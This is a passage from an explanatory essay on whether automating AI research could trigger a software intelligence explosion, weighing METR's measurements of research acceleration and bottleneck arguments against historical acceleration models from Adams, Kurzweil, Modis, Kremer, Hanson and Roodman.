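The case for a runaway, as made in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, starts from a later stage, when AI does all the research. The third link then no longer depends on how much AI helps people, and a runaway requires a return to research above 1, as in Jones's model. Eth and Davidson do not think software has improved this way in the past. Their historical estimates imply that progress would not sustain itself without AI's additional contribution.

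Available estimates put the return very close to 1, the threshold for a runaway. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1, and Tadepalli's equivalent figure for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli estimates the return for capability, which measures how quickly AI learns to do the remaining research tasks, at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both intervals include values too low for a runaway. A runaway requires both returns to exceed 1, which happened in 49% of the simulations.

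That result is compatible with the loop being too weak today. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI helps research now, while Tadepalli works out where the process leads as AI takes over more tasks. The 49% is not a forecast, because the model leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training or experiments.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the loop beyond AI software. Automated research in one sector can make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Cunningham and colleagues apply this approach to AI companies and find that the strengths of the separate loops can be added together. The total must reach 1. By their figures, the software loop contributes a little under 0.6, so money, chips and data would have to contribute a little over 0.4.

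Part of this economic loop already exists. AI companies' revenues have grown about threefold a year, and they spend some of the money on chips. But most of their funding still comes from investors, who may lose confidence. The loop looks weak in the wider economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Cunningham and colleagues expect the wider economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

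### What current measurements show

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated them on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Before the update, the horizon had been doubling about every four months, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 in METR's original data (METR, 2026).

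A drop in the doubling time from about seven months to about four is an acceleration, but it doesn't show that the acceleration sustains itself, because the companies were also increasing their staff and computing power.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. As of January 2026, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical workers.

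Real research is also messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons expected from models' index scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the expected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's November tests also included some open-ended work. Newsroom America describes one test in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. This matters for the loop because researchers have to decide what is worth testing as well as write the code to test it.

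More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimate that the company's scores on its own version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate varies with the method, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the data include models from other companies.

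METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. Outsiders cannot properly check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's assessment is still the strongest public evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research substantially. The 9% estimate came out before the assessment and relied on a survey from April, so it may already be out of date.

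A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside training compute. If overall progress has doubled because of software, algorithms must be improving about 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, the gain in labour must be the square of this number, or about 4 to 9.
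3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the gain today must be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Informal reports from Anthropic's staff suggest a gain of about twelvefold. Cotra concludes that the acceleration could compound extremely quickly. In the same calculation, however, a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the rate of progress, and the gain in labour would have to keep growing just to maintain that rate.

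Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) nevertheless shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a fully automated AI researcher, better than the best human teams, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. Before METR's assessment, even the forecaster among them who expected the fastest progress gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Anthropic's figures on automation point the same way, but they measure the loop less directly. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When decisions about AI research were compared, Claude did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,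 quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from the company's automation data that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

However, lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries, and even the share of development steps that Claude completes would not measure how strong the loop is. If all the steps used to take equally long, and Claude did 90% of them instantly while people did the rest at their old speed, research would become ten times faster. It would stay at that speed until Claude could do some of the remaining steps.

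### Harder ideas and the complexity brake

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the assumption that machine intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence and that there are good reasons to doubt it. Ideas become harder to find, a process that speeds up in one place meets bottlenecks elsewhere, and exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance.

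The last of these patterns also holds for the index that Cunningham and colleagues use, where each doubling of effective computing power adds about 4.5 points. Their threshold takes this into account, so a linear rise in test scores does not rule out a runaway if each point adds enough to research. Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer. METR has found an acceleration over one year at one company while outside inputs were growing, but the hypothesis requires an acceleration that would continue without them.

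There is strong evidence that ideas become harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) examines research productivity in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues interpret its results to mean that steady progress in these industries takes more and more research effort. AI researchers have also already made some of the easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

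A runaway can still happen as ideas get harder to find, as long as AI adds research effort fast enough to compensate. The first link of the loop already includes the past difficulty of finding ideas, so accepting the estimated return of 1 and then deducting for harder ideas counts the same problem twice. A further deduction would make sense only if the difficulty of finding ideas in AI were about to grow faster than before.

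In 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, called a related obstacle the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so progress slows. The argument works best against forecasts in which people must understand the brain before they can build a machine that matches it. Developers of today's language models have made great progress without that understanding, mainly by training large networks on large amounts of data.

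Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* applies the complexity brake to AI development. It argues that AI models will become central to the work, but that adding more agents and computing power will also produce more waste and repetition, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. METR's time horizons and its assessment of Anthropic count against this forecast so far, though waste could increase as companies run far more agents.

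### Shortages of compute, data and good experiments

A research loop can also stall if it runs out of something that more thinking cannot replace, and computing power for experiments may be one such thing. By one estimate, experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used only 10%. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tests whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Its two models produce opposite results. In one, labour easily replaces computing power, while in the other, both have to grow together.

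New algorithms may also deliver their full benefit only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is training compute multiplied by efficiency, but efficiency counts only up to the level of compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 then adds nothing until the developers get more compute. Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a sharp limit, but the example shows how many good ideas could remain mostly unused.

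AI may also speed up only some parts of the work, which would produce a growth spurt instead of a lasting acceleration. If training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, reducing one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. Software that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient by using the chip fully.

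Data could limit progress too, especially if much of the progress researchers attribute to better algorithms comes from better data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* discusses both this worry and the hope that AI systems will create training data and learning environments for their successors. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time gain, but that AI might help supply data for later stages of training. Data would then limit progress less on tasks whose answers a computer can check than on work that requires judgement.

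Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of various bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how well the analysis supports this conclusion.

An acceleration may also remain narrow. Models could become very good at making algorithms more efficient and still improve slowly at work where success is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration, which could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and software, more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that a narrow system might discover a more general way of learning and so broaden the acceleration.

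Companies could settle some of these questions by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing how much progress they make. They also propose a cheaper version that varies AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

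## Whether the history of milestones shows accelerating change

People were forecasting a climax of technological progress long before anyone could measure AI research. They list the great milestones of the past, from the origin of life to the computer, and measure the gaps between them. The gaps have shrunk from billions of years to decades, so the forecasters extend the pattern until the gaps vanish or become too short for people to follow. This method requires a fair list of milestones and some reason to expect the shrinking to continue, but no theory of how machines might improve themselves.

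### Henry Adams's law of acceleration

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), Henry Adams estimated that the useful power the world obtained from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. Part of this increase came from better engines, which by 1900 produced three or four times as much power from a ton of coal, so the tonnage grew only about 16 to 21 times. Adams checked the doubling rate against the power of ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the Atlantic on a 30,000-horsepower steamer, and halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

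Steady doubling is exponential growth. The growth rate rises over time only if doublings took longer in earlier centuries, and Adams had no statistics from before about 1820, so most of the acceleration in his law is an assumption. He proposed a doubling every 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, remarking that "the period matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted", and carried the same rate back to 1400 for convenience.

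Five years later Adams replaced coal with phases of thought. He borrowed the idea from the physicist Willard Gibbs, who had studied how substances change between solid, liquid and gas. As Hatch explains in *History, Science, and Metaphor*, Adams took Gibbs's rule to mean that a substance jumps from one phase to the next with nothing in between, and he expected history to do the same. In a 1909 essay in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he made each phase's length in years the square root of the previous phase's length. He worked out two versions because he was unsure when the Mechanical Phase of Galileo and Newton had ended or would end.

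| Phase | If the Mechanical Phase ended in 1900 | If it lasted a century longer |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, from 1600 | 300 years | 400 years, to 2000 |
| Electric | 17.5 years, to 1917 | 20 years, to 2020 |
| Ethereal | about 4 years, to 1921 | about 4.5 years, to about 2025 |

In Adams's scheme, thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" at the end of the Ethereal Phase. He left open whether a long stationary period would follow or whether people would gain control of cosmic forces. In his essay, the phrase "a straight line to infinity" describes the whole twentieth century, although Fisher and Severini attach it to the year 2025. He arbitrarily assigned the Mechanical Phase a value of 1,296. The next phase's value is the square of that, about 1.7 million, so the curve looks vertical on any scale that also shows the past.

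Adams's square-root rule never reaches a final date. Repeated square roots approach one, so after 1921 the phases would settle at about a year each and continue forever. The dates also depend on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so applying the rule in months ends the Electric Phase in 1905 instead of 1917. Adams expected physicists to supply better values, but no values would remove this dependence on the unit.

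### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law has a mechanism, which Adams's lacked. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil describes two feedback loops. In the first, the methods that one stage of evolution produces help create the next. In the second, a method that works well attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. He applies both loops to biological evolution and to technology, which he regards as its continuation. Computers are his clearest example. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he notes that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas they now use computers that work out many details of the next generation.

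Kurzweil accepts that no single technology grows exponentially for long. Each follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then leveling off. When one method stops improving, he expects another to replace it. Fisher and Severini quote him as calling the result a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last. Moore's law is the fifth curve in his history of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

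Kurzweil's best evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 bought. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He chose the machines because they were famous, which could bias the sample. But the graph is still good evidence of acceleration in one technology over one century, because speed and price are measurable and a historian does not have to decide how important each machine was.

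Kurzweil uses milestones to extend the law of accelerating returns to the whole of evolution. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the main changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. By the year 1000, a fundamental change in technology took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. The milestone chart in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) plots how long ago each milestone occurred against the time until the next one, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fall close to a straight line that crosses several of the six epochs into which he divides cosmic history.

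Kurzweil estimates that the pace of fundamental change doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the speed of the year 2000. The total is that high only if each decade is counted at the speed reached at its end (10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460). If the pace doubles smoothly, the total is about 14,800. Either total would be extraordinary, but still finite. Kurzweil says that growth will remain finite, though it will look like a rupture to people who have not enhanced their minds.

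His two best-known dates are 2029, when he expects AI to do everything that any human can do, and 2045, the year of the singularity. He kept both in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported in September 2026 that he still holds to them. His estimate of how much human intelligence will grow by 2045 has varied more. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that merging with AI will multiply it a billionfold, while the 2026 report gives a millionfold.

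Kurzweil bases the date of 2045 on his chapter on computing power, not on the milestone chart. He projects that the machine intelligence created in that year will be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. This projection would still stand if the chart were worthless, but it would then rest on trends in computing instead of a law of evolution.

### Series that converge on a date

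Other writers take the date directly from the milestones. In *2006*, a survey of the past and future of AI, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2007) lists turning points whose distance from a final date, Omega, halves each time. He measures the distances in lifetimes of 80 years and puts Omega at about 2040. Agriculture and the first permanent settlements come 128 lifetimes, or 10,240 years, before Omega, at about 8200 BC. Four entries later the distance is eight lifetimes, or 640 years, which gives 1400. The next dates are 1720, 1880, 1960, 2000, 2020 and 2030. He expected many computers to exceed the raw computing power of a human brain in 2020, and he asks whether machines might begin runaway self-improvement in 2030.

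Schmidhuber allows each date an error of not much more than 10%. For the entry at 1400, 10% of the distance to 2040 is 64 years, so its events should fall roughly between 1336 and 1464. Printing in Europe fits, since Gutenberg's press dates from about 1450. But the entry also names the Mongol Empire, which was largest in the late thirteenth century, and the Reformation, which began in 1517. With several events to choose from at each point, finding one that fits is not hard.

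A series of this kind is a form of hyperbolic growth. In Schmidhuber's list, the gap after each milestone is half the time left until Omega, so the rate of milestones at time t is:

rate = 2/(2040 − t)

The rate rises from one milestone per 320 years in 1400 to one per 40 years in 1960, and becomes infinite in 2040. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate series, from the origin of life to the information revolution, in which each interval is about 2.7 times shorter than the one before. In 2018 the social scientist Andrey Korotayev fitted one hyperbola to Panov's series and another to the milestones behind Kurzweil's chart. Both curves fitted almost perfectly, with singularities in 2027 and 2029. Korotayev thinks these dates mark a turning point after which global evolution will slow down, rather than an explosion of progress.

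### Whether the pattern is an artefact

Two lists that independently point to the late 2020s look like strong evidence, but a simple habit of memory could produce the same agreement. Suppose a historian names three events in every tenfold span of the past: three between 10 and 100 years ago, three between 100 and 1,000 years ago, and so on back to the big bang. If the events are evenly spread on this scale, they happened 1,000, 464, 215, 100, 46, 22 and 10 years ago. The event of 1,000 years ago is followed by a gap of 536 years, and the event of 100 years ago by a gap of 54 years. Every gap is about 54% of the age of the event before it:

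gap = 0.54 × age, so log(gap) = log(age) − 0.27

This is a straight line like Kurzweil's on a graph with two logarithmic axes. The gaps between milestones shrink only because the historian gives each tenfold span of time equal attention. A historian who did the same in the year 1000 would have drawn the same line, with the gaps shrinking to nothing in that year.

The actual list closely resembles this imaginary one. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012) lists 28 milestones that he distilled from the data behind Kurzweil's chart. The table shows how many fall in each age span, counting back from the year 2000. A date on a boundary is counted in the older span.

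| Years ago | Milestones | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 3 | Life on Earth, multicellular life |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 3 | Cambrian explosion, first mammals |
| 10 million to 100 million | 3 | First primates, first hominids |
| 1 million to 10 million | 2 | Split between humans and chimpanzees, stone tools |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 4 | *Homo sapiens*, domestication of fire |
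| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3 | Rock art, agriculture |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 | Writing, democracy |
| 100 to 1,000 | 3 | Printing press, steam engine |

The eight spans contain 24 milestones, an average of three each. Schmidhuber's halving rule gives almost the same density, about 3.3 per tenfold span. The acceleration may still be real, because a process that sped up towards the present could leave the same record. But neither the straight line nor a close fit to a hyperbola shows whether the acceleration is real or an illusion.

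Schmidhuber and Modis both acknowledge that the apparent acceleration may reflect how people remember the past. Schmidhuber suggests that people and history books may devote the same amount of memory to longer stretches of time the further back those stretches lie, which would explain why there have always been people predicting the end. He adds that he was born in 1963 and would like to see Omega, so he may have picked the patterns that suit him. Modis recalls someone telling him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, and wonders whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. He writes that if events seem less important the longer ago they happened, a singularity will seem near from any point in history.

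The older milestones also provide very little evidence about the date of the singularity. An event in 1400 happened 640 years before 2040 and 600 years before 2000, a difference within Schmidhuber's margin of error, so it fits a singularity in either year. Only events after about 1640 can distinguish between the two dates, and only four of the entries up to the time he was writing are that recent. The forecast therefore depends mostly on recent events, whose lasting importance is hardest to judge.

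To answer the charge that he chose milestones to fit his theory, Kurzweil combined 15 lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists differ on individual events but show the same overall trend, which is a good reply to that charge. It does not answer the objection that people remember recent events better, because all 15 compilers lived at the recent end of the record and averaging their lists does not remove a bias they share.

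The lists were also less independent than Kurzweil's count suggests. Modis, who had collected them for his own research, says that only 12 of the 15 were independent. One came without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Only Sagan's list both spanned the time from the big bang to the twentieth century and had its own dates. Most of the others came from specialists who listed events in their own fields, so the number of lists behind each milestone varies by period.

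Much of the acceleration remains even if the objection is correct. Measurements such as Adams's horsepower and Kurzweil's computing speeds do not depend on what people remember, and few historians would deny that technology changed more between 1800 and 2000 than between 800 and 1000. But the objection removes the support for the claim that a single law connects these recent changes with the evolution of the first cells and fixes the date of the singularity. That claim is also open to the charge of historicism, the belief that history follows laws that people can use to predict the future.

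### S-curves and missing milestones

Modis has a second objection, which applies even if the acceleration is real. He holds that natural growth never stays exponential and always turns out to be an S-curve. The simplest version is the logistic curve, in which growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come:

X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and a sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. When the curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the exponential is 15% higher, and from then on the two are easy to tell apart. Modis argues that growth starts to seriously affect society at about this stage, between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. It can then increase by a factor of 14 at most, which he considers too little for a singularity.

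The weak point is that nobody can know the percentage without knowing the ceiling. Oil production in the United States, one of Modis's examples, looked exponential for most of a century, and he could place its turning point only afterwards. His fits for world population show that the estimated ceiling depends heavily on the period chosen. The curve fitted to 1900 to 2009 is already flattening, while the curve fitted to the past two thousand years has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, with an uncertainty of 75%.

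Kurzweil replies that any ceiling on computing is so far away that growth will reach it only after the singularity, and that new S-curves will replace the old ones until then. Modis answers that a series of small S-curves forms a larger one, which also levels off. For example, the discovery of the stable chemical elements came in four waves over three centuries and then ended because the number of such elements is limited. Computing must have a limit too, but the shape of the curve is not enough to determine whether growth will reach it before or after 2045.

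To test the two views, Modis used the past milestones to forecast future ones. He assumed that all milestones are equally important and defined importance as the amount of change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so the amount of change is inversely proportional to that time. An exponential curve fitted to these values put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with a new one every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. A logistic curve, which fitted slightly better, put them in 2033, 2078, 2146, 2270 and 2515. Writing in 2012, Modis saw no obvious candidate for the 2009 milestone and concluded that change was about to slow down.

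The exponential forecast has failed, since change did not become infinite in 2022 or 2023. This counts against that curve more than against Kurzweil, whose predicted date is two decades later and is based on computing power. Modis warned that his method could easily be wrong by more than 20 years.

The slowdown has not clearly begun either. Many people would add the AI systems of the 2020s to the list. If the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 counts as the next milestone, it came about 27 years after Modis's last one, the spread of the internet and the sequencing of the genome, which he dates to 1995. The two gaps before that were 50 and 45 years, so the gaps would still be shrinking. A milestone in 2022 also falls about midway between the two forecasts. But choosing a milestone only four years after the event requires the kind of judgement that makes recent milestones unreliable.

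Modis's method has succeeded in some cases. Using data up to 1988, he predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all deaths in the United States, when some other forecasts were catastrophic, and the figures for the following years stayed close to his curve. He was much less successful with the internet. In *The end of the internet rush* (Modis, 2005), he declared the boom years over, with 68% of Americans online. In 2012 he wrote that the United States had already reached its ceiling of 72%. But International Telecommunication Union data reported by Asymco (2014) put American internet use at 81% that year, and it has since risen to about 92%.

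Internet use did follow an S-curve, since no more than 100% of people can be online, but Modis mistook a temporary slowdown for the ceiling. Part of the later growth probably came from smartphones, which gave people a cheaper and easier way to go online just as growth through home computers was slowing. Kurzweil's cascade predicts this kind of replacement, but a curve fitted to the earlier technology could not have forecast it.

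## What population and economic growth show

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a formula for world population that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a hyperbola to them:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

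Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The fitted date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day was a joke, chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday. Population counts avoid the main weakness of milestone charts, which is that someone has to judge which events were important. The table compares the formula with the United Nations estimates in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

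| 1 January | Formula | UN figure | Formula as a multiple of the UN figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 2.99 billion | 0.93 |
| 2000 | 6.89 billion | 6.13 billion | 1.12 |
| 2026 | 205 billion | 8.27 billion | 25 |

The predicted doomsday date passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. The formula was accurate for longer than its reputation suggests, and the actual population stayed above its predictions until about 1994. By then the formula required growth of 3% a year, but actual growth was under 1.5% and had been falling, with interruptions, since 1963. Total population can therefore keep matching a curve for decades after the growth pattern behind the curve has ended.

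### More people, more ideas

Animals that compete for food usually multiply more slowly as they become more crowded. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that people are different because they communicate and can work together against nature, so a larger population grows faster. The economist Michael Kremer gave this idea a firmer basis in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His model, in its simplest form, has three steps:

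1. Anyone may have a useful idea, and everybody can use it afterwards, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people, g·P.
2. Better technology lets the same land feed more people, and population rises until income per person is back at subsistence. Suppose that a 1% improvement supports m% more people.
3. Population then grows at the rate m·g·P, which means that dP/dt = m·g·P².

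This is the growth equation for self-improving machines with r = 2, so it has a finite-time singularity. Its solution is a hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1. The 1960 paper found an exponent of 0.990, with an error of 0.009. With that paper's constant, each additional billion people adds about 0.56 percentage points to the growth rate. The population of 2.99 billion at the start of 1960 should therefore have been growing by 1.7% a year, and the UN figure for that year is 1.6%.

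Kremer tested the model on population estimates spanning a million years and found, as Ord summarises it, that the growth rate was roughly proportional to population size. The oldest estimates are very weak evidence. The economist Robin Hanson notes in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) that all the estimates in this series for dates before 10,000 BC came from one author's speculations, which were then forty years old.

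Kremer's other test compared societies that had lost contact with one another when the seas rose at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the connected peoples of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed in order by those of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Larger regions had more advanced technology, as the model predicts, although they also differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

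A single hyperbola may not describe the whole of history. Yakovenko finds that population grew roughly exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BC, increasing about 2.7-fold every 2,800 years. It then followed a slowly accelerating curve that would reach infinity in 3130. Around 1700 the yearly increase roughly quadrupled, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Only the data from about 1700 to 2000 fit a hyperbola that reaches infinity near the present, in 2030.

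### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Kremer's second step requires people to have more surviving children as their incomes rise. This stopped happening in one country after another during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Death rates fell first, which sped up population growth, and then birth rates fell, which slowed it. Demographers call this sequence the demographic transition. Kremer included a correction for the slowdown.

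The world's average birth rate has dropped from about 5 children per woman in 1950 to a little above 2, according to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*. If each additional billion people still added 0.56 points to the growth rate, population would now be growing by 4.6% a year, but the UN puts the rate for 2026 at 0.83%.

Rising incomes can't be the whole explanation for falling birth rates. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) quotes the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who find that birth rates have dropped mainly outside the rich countries and among women with less money and schooling. They think none of the usual explanations fits this pattern. They conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none, and they think the global birth rate has probably already fallen below replacement,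 the level at which each generation just replaces itself.

They project that world population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. The UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko expected a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, but the UN's estimates passed that level in 2025. Those estimates are slightly higher than the World Bank figures he used.

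The failed forecast counts against only one half of Kremer's loop, the claim that more ideas lead to more people. Larger populations may still produce more ideas, but those ideas now raise incomes instead. Any continued acceleration would therefore have to appear in economic output, which kept growing quickly after population growth began to slow.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson thinks economic growth accelerates in steps, with long periods of steady exponential growth separated by fairly sudden switches to a much faster rate. Von Foerster and Kremer saw a smooth acceleration instead. Hanson published a popular version of his account, *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum in 2008.

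| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold | 10 by 2008 |

Hanson infers that if the next switch resembles the last two, the world economy will soon double every week to every month. But 15 years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. His shorter range of a week to a month fits his 1998 model, in which the industrial mode has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years and is still replacing the old one.

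Three doubling times give only two jumps, too few to forecast the next one with any precision. If future jumps vary in the same way as past ones on a logarithmic scale, the standard statistical method gives a 50% chance that the next speed-up will be between about 35-fold and 420-fold. The 95% range runs from a slowdown of more than 10,000-fold to a speed-up of several hundred million-fold, which includes every change that anyone has seriously proposed.

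The first of the three doubling times depends heavily on an assumption of steady growth. Hanson takes a population of about 10,000 two million years ago and about 4 million when farming began, and assumes it grew steadily in between. That gives 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years, but the same two figures would also fit a long period of no growth followed by a rapid expansion.

The result also depends on how many modes the model includes. An alternative model in the 1998 paper adds a mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. It fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7% for the three-mode model, but under it the next doubling time could be anything from a few weeks to four years. Hanson prefers the three-mode model because nobody can say what the extra mode would represent. This is reasonable, but much of the forecast's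 apparent precision comes from that choice.

Hanson checked how the models would have performed in the past. Using only data up to 1900, the model with the extra mode predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted a 22-fold increase and placed the full arrival of industry in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that estimates of growth rates are more reliable than estimates of timing. The next mode is already overdue if industry lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, but it comes around 2075 if the right comparison is the evolution of animal brains, which doubled in size about 16 times before humans appeared.

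### Roodman's fit to world output

Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* treats it as undisputed that growth since the Industrial Revolution has been far faster than before, and leaves open whether a new mode or continuous acceleration was responsible. The most careful case for continuous acceleration comes from Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. He fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BC to 2019. Leaving out the shocks and a constant term, it is:

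growth rate = s·Y^B

Y is output, s sets the pace of growth and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to output. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

He hoped that the shocks would make infinite output possible without making it certain, but in the model it is still almost certain. Starting from output in 2019, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69, and the median date at which it does is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Starting from 10,000 BC, which gives the shocks far longer to act, the median date is 1527. Output becomes infinite by 3000 BC in one simulated history, and in others it still has not done so by AD 5000.

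Roodman also tested the model against each period using only earlier data, and described the results for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where he worked. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions. If the model were right, three such results in a row would have a probability of only about one in a thousand. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been lower than the model predicted. The nineteenth century therefore looks like a real break, consistent with Hanson's account, and recent growth looks like a departure from the model's curve.

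The gap has widened since 2019. Near its end date, a hyperbola of this kind grows at a yearly rate of 1/B divided by the years remaining. For 2026, with 21 years remaining, that rate is between 8% and 9%, while the world economy has been growing at about 3%.

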